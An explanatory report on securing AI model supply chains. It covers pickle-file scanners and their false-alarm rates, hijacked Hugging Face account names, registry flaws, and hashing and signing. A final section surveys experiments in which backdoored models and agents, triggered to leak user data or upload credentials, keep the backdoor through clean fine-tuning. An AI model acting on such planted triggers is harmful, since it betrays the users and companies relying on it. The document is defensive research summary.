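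Fickling, from Trail of Bits, flags any import that isn't on its list of allowed imports. According to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), an import can go on the list only if it can't run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other objects, or start loading another pickle. To write a list suited to machine learning, the company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most used the same few imports. Fickling can also enforce the list while a file loads, which makes it a restricted loader.

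PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines lists of forbidden and allowed imports, and flags imports it doesn't recognise. It reports the name of each dangerous import. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, it also returns different codes for a clean file, malware and a failed scan. A company's software can therefore treat a failed scan differently from a clean one, if it is written to check the code.

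The six-instruction pickle that displays "hello" imports only the print function. A scanner with a list of forbidden functions would flag the file only if print were on the list, and a scanner with a list of allowed functions would flag it only if print were missing, regardless of what the file does with print.

### How DITTO judges context

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues developed, follows a pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It works in four steps.

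1. DITTO uses the software that would normally load the model, such as PyTorch, to open the file and find the pickles inside. It takes over before that software runs them.
2. It goes through the instructions in order and carries out routine ones, such as putting text on the stack. For an import, call or alteration that could be dangerous, it creates a placeholder that records what the instruction would have done and with which arguments.
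3. It selects the placeholders that involve anything outside PyTorch's list of approved functions and classes. It then works backwards to find the earlier steps they depend on, and discards the rest.
4. A language model reads the remaining steps, describes how the file uses each function and judges the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

For the "hello" pickle, DITTO would create one placeholder for print and another for the result of calling print with "hello", without displaying anything on the screen. DITTO instructs the language model to treat any action as malicious unless it helps load the model's structure or weights, so the language model should flag this file even though the message is harmless.

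Context matters most for functions with both harmless and malicious uses. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged Ultralytics/YOLO11 because it uses getattr. DITTO judged it harmless because the file uses getattr only to rebuild part of the model. Another model in the study imported eval, which runs text as Python code, and called it on text the attacker had supplied. DITTO reduced that file's 258 recorded steps to the two that mattered and judged it malicious.

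This reduction also makes the language model more accurate. The average file in the study produced 2,995 recorded steps, of which DITTO kept 404. When the language model received every step instead, false alarms rose from seven to 50, and DITTO could not finish analysing eight files.

### Four scanners on 1,051 models

Qin and colleagues first tested the three older scanners on 706 harmless models from Hugging Face. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of them, or about 25%. The 706 included 21 models chosen because Hugging Face had labelled them unsafe, and PickleScan flagged all 21. Its false positive rate on the others was 22.8%.

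The researchers then compared all four scanners on a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Some tools could not analyse every file, so the error rates below cover only the files each tool analysed. DITTO's rates are averages over three runs.

| Scanner | Models analysed | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 |
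| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 |

ModelScan's error rates are misleadingly low because they exclude the models it failed to analyse, about a fifth of the total. It called seven malicious models safe, which was 8.4% of the malicious models it analysed, so it must have analysed about 83 of the 92 malicious models and caught about 76. PickleScan's 0% false negative rate also excludes some malicious models that it could not analyse. Whether those would have reached a user depends on what the user's software does after a failed scan.

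Fickling flagged almost every harmless model in Qin and colleagues' test, but Trail of Bits reports that it cleared 99% of safe files and caught every malicious one. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which allows only a few basic Python types, while Trail of Bits used the longer list it had written for machine learning. Trail of Bits' test also favored its tool, because the allowed list and the safe test files both came from Hugging Face repositories, and the malicious files were copies of safe ones with attack code added. The 99.5% from Qin and colleagues is therefore a poor estimate of how often Fickling flags harmless models with the longer list, and the 99% from Trail of Bits may be too high.

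DITTO's results need similar caution because Qin and colleagues built most of the benchmark themselves. Of the 959 harmless models, 706 came from the first test, whose results guided DITTO's design. The researchers labelled these models harmless after inspecting them by hand, so any mistakes they made would carry over into the benchmark. They also made nine of the 92 malicious models, including seven that none of the older scanners could analyse.

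The other 83 malicious models came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall. Existing scanners had already identified nearly all the models in that collection, so detecting them is weak evidence that a tool would detect a new kind of attack. A stronger test would use models that other people gathered after DITTO was finished.

The results also depend on which language model DITTO uses. It normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors on the benchmark. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, it wrongly flagged only three harmless models but missed 24 of the 92 malicious ones. Those 24 were obvious demonstrations, such as files that run a command to display a message. Missing them is a more serious error for users who want to stop all unexpected code than for those who want to stop only code that does damage.

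Qin and colleagues examined all 20 false alarms from DITTO's three runs. In seven, the language model's output was contradictory. For example, one output described only standard loading steps in an NVIDIA model but rated the model likely malicious. In the other 13, the recorded steps contained too little information to show that the file was harmless, so the language model flagged it as a precaution.

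Text in a file could also mislead the language model. DITTO passed a preliminary test of this, but its developers warn that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. They suggest checking doubtful verdicts against the recorded steps, which don't depend on the language model.

Attack studies have repeatedly produced files that current scanners miss. In 2025, Trail of Bits confirmed that Hugging Face's scanners could still miss a malicious pickle file.

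### Hugging Face's scanners and labels

Hugging Face shows results from several scanners. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, checks every file for known malware, but Hugging Face notes that it does not cover pickle exploits. For those, the company runs its own scan, which lists a pickle's imports beside the file and highlights suspicious ones. Two commercial scanners, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's, look for malicious code in pickles and other formats. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which checks files with many antivirus programs, announced that its results would appear too. The Hugging Face page links to VirusTotal's full report.

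The pickle scan labels files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe" based on their imports, not their makers' intentions. "Unsafe" means the scan found an import on Hugging Face's list of dangerous imports, while "caution" probably covers imports that are on neither that list nor the list of safe ones. Hugging Face maintains both lists on a "best-effort" basis and tells users that they are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

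Model files that scanners label "unsafe" are usually not malicious. JFrog (2025) analysed every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad. However, the survey by Qin and colleagues also found that all 21 of the "unsafe" files they inspected were harmless.

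JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. This was partly because scanners gave the label to any Keras model with a Lambda layer, whatever the layer did. The model vgg16_light received the same label, although its Lambda layer opened the Windows calculator and could just as easily have run a harmful command. JFrog says users now ignore these labels because there are so many.

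A bad scan result leads to a warning, and Hugging Face's documentation does not mention blocking the download. People who load models from a program may not see the warning, since Protect AI had found by mid-2024 that a program could load a flagged model without one. In a 2025 forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user who downloads models from the command line wanted to see the results before downloading. The reply pointed to an option, off by default, that retrieves them with the list of files.

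Hugging Face can stop downloads by disabling a repository, which it decides separately from whether to label it. For example, it disabled one of the AI agent's repositories, which ThreatRoundup notes had drawn no warning.

Some commercial tools block models automatically. JFrog sells a proxy, a server between a company and the hub, that refuses models JFrog considers high-risk. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian customers, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models* says that a company using its Python toolkit must instead write its own code to allow or block a model after the scan.

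### When malicious files are rare

In the benchmark, DITTO caught 92 malicious models and raised about seven false alarms, so about 93% of its alarms were correct. That share would be far lower on a hub, where malicious models are much rarer than in the benchmark, in which about one in 11 models was malicious.

Suppose a hub holds a million files and ten of them are malicious. A scanner catches all ten and has a false positive rate of 0.7%, like DITTO's. The number of false alarms is then:

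0.007 × 999,990 ≈ 7,000

The scanner raises 7,010 alarms, and ten of them, about one in 700, are real, even though it misses nothing. With a 25% false positive rate, like PickleScan's in the first test, it would raise about 250,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 25,000 would be real.

Nobody knows how many malicious files a hub holds, but published counts suggest ten per million is a plausible order of magnitude. The GGUF scan that Faisal describes found about 22 malicious repositories per million, and Zhao and colleagues found about 129 malicious models per million.

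| Malicious files per million | Real alarms at a 0.7% false positive rate | Real alarms at a 25% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 22 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 11,400 |
| 129 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 1,900 |

JFrog's figure implies that up to one in 25 "unsafe" labels was correct, which is better than any result in the table. This is probably because Hugging Face uses that label sparingly. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, only 21 of the 8,859 scanned files (about 0.2%) were labelled "unsafe", while 34% were labelled either "caution" or "unsafe". PickleScan's 25% in the first test is much closer to the 34%, so it apparently includes milder flags.

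If ten files in a million are malicious, a scanner can wrongly flag only about one harmless file in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real. A benchmark with 959 harmless models is far too small to confirm such a low rate. A scanner with a false positive rate of 0.3% would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 959, yet it would raise 3,000 false alarms in a million files. DITTO's perfect score with Gemini is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that a hub could act on every alarm.

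### Blocking and warning

If a hub blocked every file that DITTO flagged in this example, it would block about 7,000 harmless files to stop ten malicious ones. This would be worthwhile only if stopping one attack prevented more harm than blocking 700 harmless files would cause. That is possible, since one stolen password can be very expensive for a company. But some harmless files have millions of downloads a month, and blocking one could break many products. At a false positive rate of 25%, the hub would lose a quarter of its harmless files, which few users would accept.

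The hub could have people check each alarm before blocking anything. If each check took 15 minutes, 7,000 alarms would take 1,750 hours, or about a year's work for one person. The 250,000 alarms from the less accurate scanner would take about 36 years. Some companies pay others to do this checking. The security company Mend verifies Hugging Face's "unsafe" tags and tells customers which ones are false positives, according to its documentation, *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*.

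A second scanner can reduce the number of alarms to review. If it cleared 99% of the 7,000 false alarms and kept all ten real ones, 80 alarms would remain and one in eight would be real. JFrog's product works in two stages, first finding models that run code when loaded and then analysing whether that code is malicious. A second stage helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as flagging any unusual import.

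A false warning does less harm than wrongly blocking a file, because people can still use it. Warnings are therefore a reasonable default for a hub with millions of files and a small staff. However, a warning protects only people who notice and heed it, and each false alarm gives them another reason to ignore warnings.

Blocking makes more sense for a company's own registry, which handles fewer models. A company that considers 200 harmless pickle models in a year would get one or two false alarms at a rate of 0.7%, and its security team could look into each one. At 25% it would get about 50, which the team could still check with more work. The rule that Cloudsmith describes, which refuses any model without a "SAFE" result, would have refused about 34% of the scanned pickle files in the survey by Qin and colleagues. A company could accept this if most of the models it wants also come in safetensors,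 but a hub that did the same would remove thousands of popular files.

### Learned behaviour and the case for scanning

None of these tests measured whether a scanner can find backdoored weights, and the tools' designs give little reason to expect that they can. If a clean sentiment classifier and a version backdoored to favour a made-up brand were both saved as pickles, the two files would import the same PyTorch functions and call them in the same order to rebuild arrays of the same shapes. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling examine the imports, so they would treat the two files identically. DITTO would discard the array-rebuilding steps as routine, so the difference would not be in the input to its language model.

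A scanner would have to work out how the weights affect the model's answers on unseen inputs to tell the two classifiers apart, and that needs different methods. JFrog's scanner does look for architectural backdoors, but those are visible in the model's structure. A "safe" label on the brand-favouring classifier would be correct about the code in its file, but a company would be mistaken to treat it as a judgement of the model's behaviour.

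Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little time and many people continue to load pickles. The older scanners took about a fifth of a second per model in the benchmark. DITTO took about four seconds, so one machine would need about 49 days to scan a million files. A hub could divide the work among many machines or use DITTO only on files that a faster scanner had flagged. The scanners also caught most of the known attacks in the benchmark, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to do more than copy a published example.

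Scanners also help with files that restricted loaders refuse. If PyTorch rejects a harmless YOLO model, the user must decide whether to approve the extra functions, and DITTO's account of how the file uses them is better evidence than a name in an error message. A restricted loader may also stop a malicious file that a scanner misses. Protect AI recommends scanning a model before working on it, after training and before deployment, because someone could tamper with the file between these stages. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, still advises users to avoid pickle where they can and choose a safer format such as safetensors.

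## Substituted models, registry weaknesses and signing

A clean scan result helps only if the user receives the file that the scanner examined. A user may download a model with a look-alike name, request the right name after a stranger has taken it over, or load a file that was altered in storage. Security researchers have audited hubs and registries for these weaknesses. Their audits can show that a substitution is possible, often because the auditors carried one out themselves, but not how often attackers do it.

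### Look-alike names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in google/gemma-7b. An impostor can imitate either part. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts whose names resemble those of known organisations, a tactic attackers had already used on Python and JavaScript package registries. HiddenLayer counts the fake Privacy Filter, which came from an account called Open-OSS, as an example of this tactic.

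In the first large-scale search for impostors, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and flagged 1,574 suspected impostors, or about one model in 650. Only 10.4% of these, about 164 models, had suspicious and harmful characteristics, so most of the flagged models may be harmless. The search would also have missed imitations of any model outside the top 100. Among 127,011 organisations, the researchers found 302 with look-alike names, and 4.8% of the 302 showed clear malicious intent.

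A name that closely resembles another is weaker evidence of impersonation for models than for software packages, because people who fine-tune or compress a model often keep its name and add a few characters. Thousands of legitimate models therefore have names close to a famous one. *I see models being a whole other thing*, a 2023 study of model names, concludes that detectors built for software packages would catch some impostor models but miss those that exploit how people name models.

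Hugging Face lets an organisation verify its identity by showing that it controls a web domain, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). This helps users tell a company's real account from an imitation if they check, but it gives no information about the models in the account.

### Abandoned account names

A program can also request the right name and get the wrong model. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner could then upload a model with the same name as one of the old account's models, and programs that still used that name would download the replacement.

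Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented organisation, DentalAI, whose model finds tooth decay in images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request the model get an error, so their developers can notice the problem. If a stranger later registers the name DentalAI and uploads a replacement, the programs start working again, using the stranger's model.

A change of ownership is harder to notice. Suppose another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs continue to work. If DentalAI's staff then delete the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirection stops and the programs receive the stranger's model, with no error to alert developers.

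Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. On Google's Vertex AI, the researchers found models that Google still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that gave them remote access to the machine running it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they got into its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the Azure service that ran the model. They later removed the harmful code from both models.

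The team also searched GitHub and found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to models whose account names were free to register. Such a project is in danger only if someone takes over the name and the project's users then download the model.

After receiving Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. The scans might still miss a name that someone else takes over between one scan and the next. Unit 42 described no fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk still existed.

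### Changes made inside a hub

Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. A bot called SFconvertbot then sent the converted file to the model's owner as a proposed change to the repository. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the service used the script that the safetensors auditors had criticised for loading pickles without restrictions.

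A malicious checkpoint could therefore run code inside the service meant to make checkpoints safer. HiddenLayer concluded that an attacker could have taken the bot's access key and used it to propose changes to any repository on the site. An attacker could also have altered the service to tamper with every model it converted, and the output would still have been valid safetensors files, but with different weights.

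Model owners had little reason to doubt the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, including one that Google accepted for an image model with 3.8 million downloads a month. A conversion that added a backdoor would have looked like any other. The contribution count indicates how widely people trusted the bot and is not a count of altered models. HiddenLayer did not take the bot's key and detected no sign of tampering in the Google model.

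HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the weakness before publishing, so that Hugging Face could shut down or secure the service. The article mentions no fix. A converter that uses a restricted loader would reject such a checkpoint, unless the loader itself had a flaw.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it found its published software packages and container images clean. At the time, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved, according to Fortune (2026).

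### How a registry can make a bad model look trustworthy

A company's registry protects staff from later changes on a hub because it keeps its own copy of each model, but the copy can also hide where a model came from. Suppose an engineer imports a sentiment classifier from Hugging Face, a colleague measures its accuracy, and the team approves it as "review-classifier, version 1". Other teams see the internal name and the approval, but may not see which account published the model or a warning the hub adds a week later.

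Public services redistribute models in the same way. Kaggle offers thousands of models that came from Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found several listed there whose original account names a stranger could take over. Someone using Kaggle or Vertex AI could therefore receive a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

Approval is most useful if the person who uploads a model can't also approve it, and if nobody can replace the files of an approved version. Otherwise an employee, or an attacker with an employee's password, could wait until a harmless model had passed inspection and then replace it with a different one, and the registry would still show the same name, version and approval.

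A flaw in MLflow allowed this kind of replacement. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, one way of uploading files to an MLflow server did not check whether the user had permission to change them, so a user could overwrite other people's models. The flaw affected servers that themselves handle model file storage. OSV rates it critical (9.0 out of 10) because a replaced model could run code on the machines of everyone who loaded it.

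GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026), dated 26 May, lists version 3.10.0 as the fix. Both records also list a 3.10.1 development version as affected, so a company would be wise to install a newer version.

Three more MLflow flaws from 2026 exposed information without letting anyone replace a model:

- Outsiders could read files on the server without an account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, is dated 11 May. Version 3.10.0 fixed the flaw, according to Corgea's *MLflow allows an unauthenticated remote attacker to read arbitrary files*.
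- Any logged-in user could list every version of every registered model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) appeared on 21 May, and OSV's *CVE-2026-2734* again gives 3.10.0 as the fix.
- A logged-in user could create a model version that pointed to another user's files, and then read them. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148* (2026) dates publication to 17 August and the fix to version 3.15.0.

These leaks could still help someone substitute a model by showing which models a company uses and where it keeps them. Only version 3.15.0 or later has all four fixes. Updating doesn't reveal whether somebody replaced a model beforehand, but comparing the stored files with an earlier record of their contents would.

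### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash provides such a record. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash or digest. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin with 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the result completely. The same input always gives the same hash, and finding a second file with the same SHA-256 hash is infeasible.

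A company could use hashes to protect an approved model as follows.

1. When the security team approves the model, its software computes the hash of every file and stores the results where the uploader can't change them.
2. Before a server loads the model, it computes the hashes again.
3. If any hash differs from the stored one, the server refuses to load the model.

A matching hash proves that the files are the ones the team approved, but not who made them or whether they were safe. The source of the expected hash also matters, because if a hub displays a hash beside a file, an attacker who controls the repository can replace the file and the hub will display the new file's hash.

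Hashing takes little time for most models. When the developers of a model-signing library tested it on a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing the 30 GB repository of Llama 3.1 8B took about one second. Hashing the largest repository they tried, the 2.3 TB Llama 3.1 405B, took 32 minutes.

Pinning a version means setting a program to download a specific commit from a repository instead of the latest one. The commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the repository's contents and history at that point. Unit 42 recommends pinning as a defence against reused account names. If a stranger recreates a deleted repository, a program that requests the old commit will get an error unless the stranger has restored that exact commit. Pinning still relies on the hub to deliver the right files unless the user's software recomputes their hashes.

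For example, suppose a company downloads a sentiment classifier on Monday, tests it and pins that commit. If the uploader adds a password-stealing script on Wednesday, the company won't receive it, but anyone who always loads the latest version will. Pinning also protects against a malicious chat template added later, as in the Mir2k case.

But suppose the uploader had trained the classifier, before Monday, to call every review of a made-up brand favourable. The pinned commit would contain that backdoor, and the company would keep loading it even if the uploader published clean weights on Friday. An internal copy would also keep the backdoor, which is why Unit 42 advises companies to scan and verify a model before they copy it.

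### What a digital signature adds

A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but it doesn't identify who recorded it. A digital signature identifies the signer using a pair of keys. The publisher signs the file with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but can't use that key to create a new signature.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how the format covers a whole model, not just its weights.

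1. The publisher's software computes the hash of every file, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces that the model can process.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list with the private key.
3. It saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.
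5. It then checks the signature on the list and whether the signer is the publisher the user expected.

If someone changes a single weight, the file's hash no longer matches the signed list of hashes, and editing the list to match invalidates the signature. Signing a short list or digest avoids running the signing calculation on the entire model. *Sentry* (2025) describes the same approach in Sigstore, a widely used system for signing software.

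The last step is easy to get wrong. Anyone can create a key pair, so a valid signature from an unknown key proves very little. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS. Signing would have protected users only if their software had required OpenAI's signature.

Sigstore ties signatures to accounts people already have, so publishers don't need to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for around ten minutes, that links a temporary key to that login. The publisher signs the model and can throw the key away. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that allows additions but not deletions.

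The log can't stop someone who has stolen a publisher's login from signing a model, but a publisher who watches the log can spot a signature they didn't make and warn users. Stolen logins are a realistic problem, since researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. If a publisher signs with a separate account, someone who steals only the hub token can upload a model but can't sign it as the publisher.

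| What happened | Pinned version | Hash recorded at approval | Check for the publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads a harmful new version | Keeps the old version | Detects the change | Accepts the new version if the publisher signed it |
| A stranger takes over an abandoned account name | Download normally fails | Detects the change | Rejects the model if the stranger can't sign as the old publisher |
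| Someone overwrites a file in a registry | May not notice | Detects the change | Rejects the file |
| The publisher trained a backdoor into the weights before signing | Keeps the backdoor | Finds no change | Accepts the backdoored weights |

None of the three checks examines what the model has learned. If the maker of the brand-favouring classifier signed it, the signature would prove that the classifier came from that person. It would not help the company discover the backdoor, though it could help investigators after the discovery.

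A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign the weights but leave out templates and configuration files, which an attacker can then change without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent the attack the paper describes. The OpenSSF format makes this possible, but the publisher has to include all the files.

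### Copies that the signature doesn't cover

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the files that the original developer signed. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy and publishes it as a GGUF file. Because its weights are stored differently, the copy can't match the hashes in the developer's signature.

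The person who made the copy could sign it too, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this would prove only who made the copy. Someone who added a backdoor during quantization could also sign the result. To show that the copy is faithful, another person has to quantize the original weights in the same way and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded all the information the test required, although the source material was available for 148. The GGUF format has no field for the software environment used to make the file, and only 19 model cards listed the version of llama.cpp, the program used for quantizing.

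Quantized model files are often reproducible once the missing build details are supplied. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the model cards alone. When they added a build setting for the quantizing software and, for some models, the exact recipe for each array, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM processors. They also found a build setting that made the output identical on every platform they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure. llama.cpp does not use that setting by default.

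Even an exact match does not rule out a backdoor in the original weights. Quantization without tampering can carry the backdoor into the copy, and anyone who repeats the process will get the same backdoored file. Liu and Tsai say their method does not detect malicious original weights.

Fine-tuning causes a similar problem because it changes the weights, so the model needs a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that some products combine several models, templates and small sets of extra weights as they run. Each part may come from a different publisher, so a user would need to check every signature and know that the combination is the intended one.

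### Who signs and who checks

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 said that verifying that a downloaded model came from its claimed author was an open problem. The tools have improved since. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library it had developed with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The OpenSSF format followed two months later, and the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has since published guidance on signing for model makers and users.

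NVIDIA was an early adopter of model signing. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. This does not cover other publishers' models.

Google tested a more automatic approach on Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which a publisher uploads a model as usual and the hub signs it with the publisher's Kaggle identity. The hub then checks the signature and displays the model as "signed", and users can repeat the check themselves. This requires almost no effort from publishers, but it makes the signature depend on the hub account, so an attacker who took over the account might be able to sign as its owner. Such a hub would also have to prevent anyone who registered an abandoned name from inheriting the old owner's signing identity.

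Earlier studies found that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the site's own option for signing uploads. A publisher has to create a key, protect it and remember to use it, but gains little because public code rarely checks who made a model.

Signature checking is still less developed than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers have begun to sign models, but that companies still have to set up the checks by hand when their servers download them. Red Hat's server software includes a tool that can automate this. It verifies a model's signature before a program that uses the model starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that program for checking.

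## Experiments with backdoored checkpoints passed to fine-tuners

A checkpoint can pass every hash and signature check and still contain a backdoor. To test whether fine-tuning removes backdoors, researchers plant one in a model, fine-tune the model on clean data as an unsuspecting user would, and check whether the trigger still works. In some experiments the trigger almost stops working, and in others it works as well as before.

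### How a backdoor fits into ordinary weights

Training software adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains on a mixture of normal examples with correct answers and triggered examples with the answers the attacker wants. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, write this as a sum of two losses, which in simplified notation is:

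L = L_clean + L_backdoor

The sentiment classifier that favours a made-up brand gives each label a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the wanted label. Before the attack, it might give the correct label of an ordinary review a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. It might give the attacker's label, "favourable", a probability of only 2% on an unfavourable review of the brand, for a loss of 3.91 and a total of 3.92.

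Training on the mixture can bring the second loss down to 0.01 too. This hardly affects the first loss, because the brand name almost never occurs in ordinary reviews. A company that tests the classifier on ordinary reviews measures only the first loss, which is 0.01 with or without the backdoor.

Experiments usually report two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the behaviour its maker intended. For example, if a brand name is the trigger and a backdoored classifier labels 190 of 200 unfavourable reviews containing it as favourable, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. For agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, researchers often report the share of tasks completed instead of clean accuracy.

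An attack success rate means little without a baseline, because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's answer too. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) report that a clean model sorting news articles into four topics chose the attacker's topic for 25% of test inputs.

A backdoor usually leaves clean accuracy about the same, but there are exceptions. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the number of software tasks it solved fell from 101 to 20 out of 300. Comparing the model with the original would have revealed a problem but not its cause.

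### Early demonstrations

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the problem in *BadNets*. They trained a detector for US traffic signs to misread stop signs with a small sticker, then retrained part of the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer in another country might. The Swedish version worked normally on ordinary images, but its accuracy fell by 25% on average when the sticker was present. Retraining had not removed the backdoor, though it now caused errors in general instead of one chosen error.

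In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in pretrained language models, then fine-tuned the models to classify sentiment and to detect toxic language and spam. The backdoors could survive fine-tuning even when the attacker knew little about the fine-tuner's data and training procedure, as is the case for someone who uploads a model to a public hub.

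In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. As part of this demonstration, called PoisonGPT, the company uploaded the model to Hugging Face under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI". The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. The demonstration didn't test whether the change would survive fine-tuning.

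Direct editing of this kind may work less well today. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several published attacks under the same conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models no longer worked on recent open ones.

### Agents fine-tuned on clean data

A backdoor can make an agent take a harmful action, not just misclassify an input. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. They used the standard benchmarks τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve customers, and WebArena, in which it navigates websites.

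The researchers fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data. The τ-Bench agents had learned the backdoor from retail tasks. The researchers fine-tuned them on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples, each with 70 airline tasks and the rest general examples of tool use. The attack success rate on airline tasks was still above 90%. For WebArena, they used the same dataset as in the original training, without the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

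Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for each task it completes. Three passes through 200 clean retail tasks raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost a reward for leaking data. Even if it had appeared, the agent could have leaked a customer's details and still earned the reward by completing the customer's request. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training can also leave backdoors in place.

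In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with software-engineering agents. In three models, they planted a backdoor that made the agent upload a credentials file when it read a certain comment in code. They then trained each model for 3,000 steps on clean examples of successful repairs, followed by reinforcement learning.

| Model size | Attack success before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
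|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Each rate comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case. In another test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know why, or whether it would happen again.

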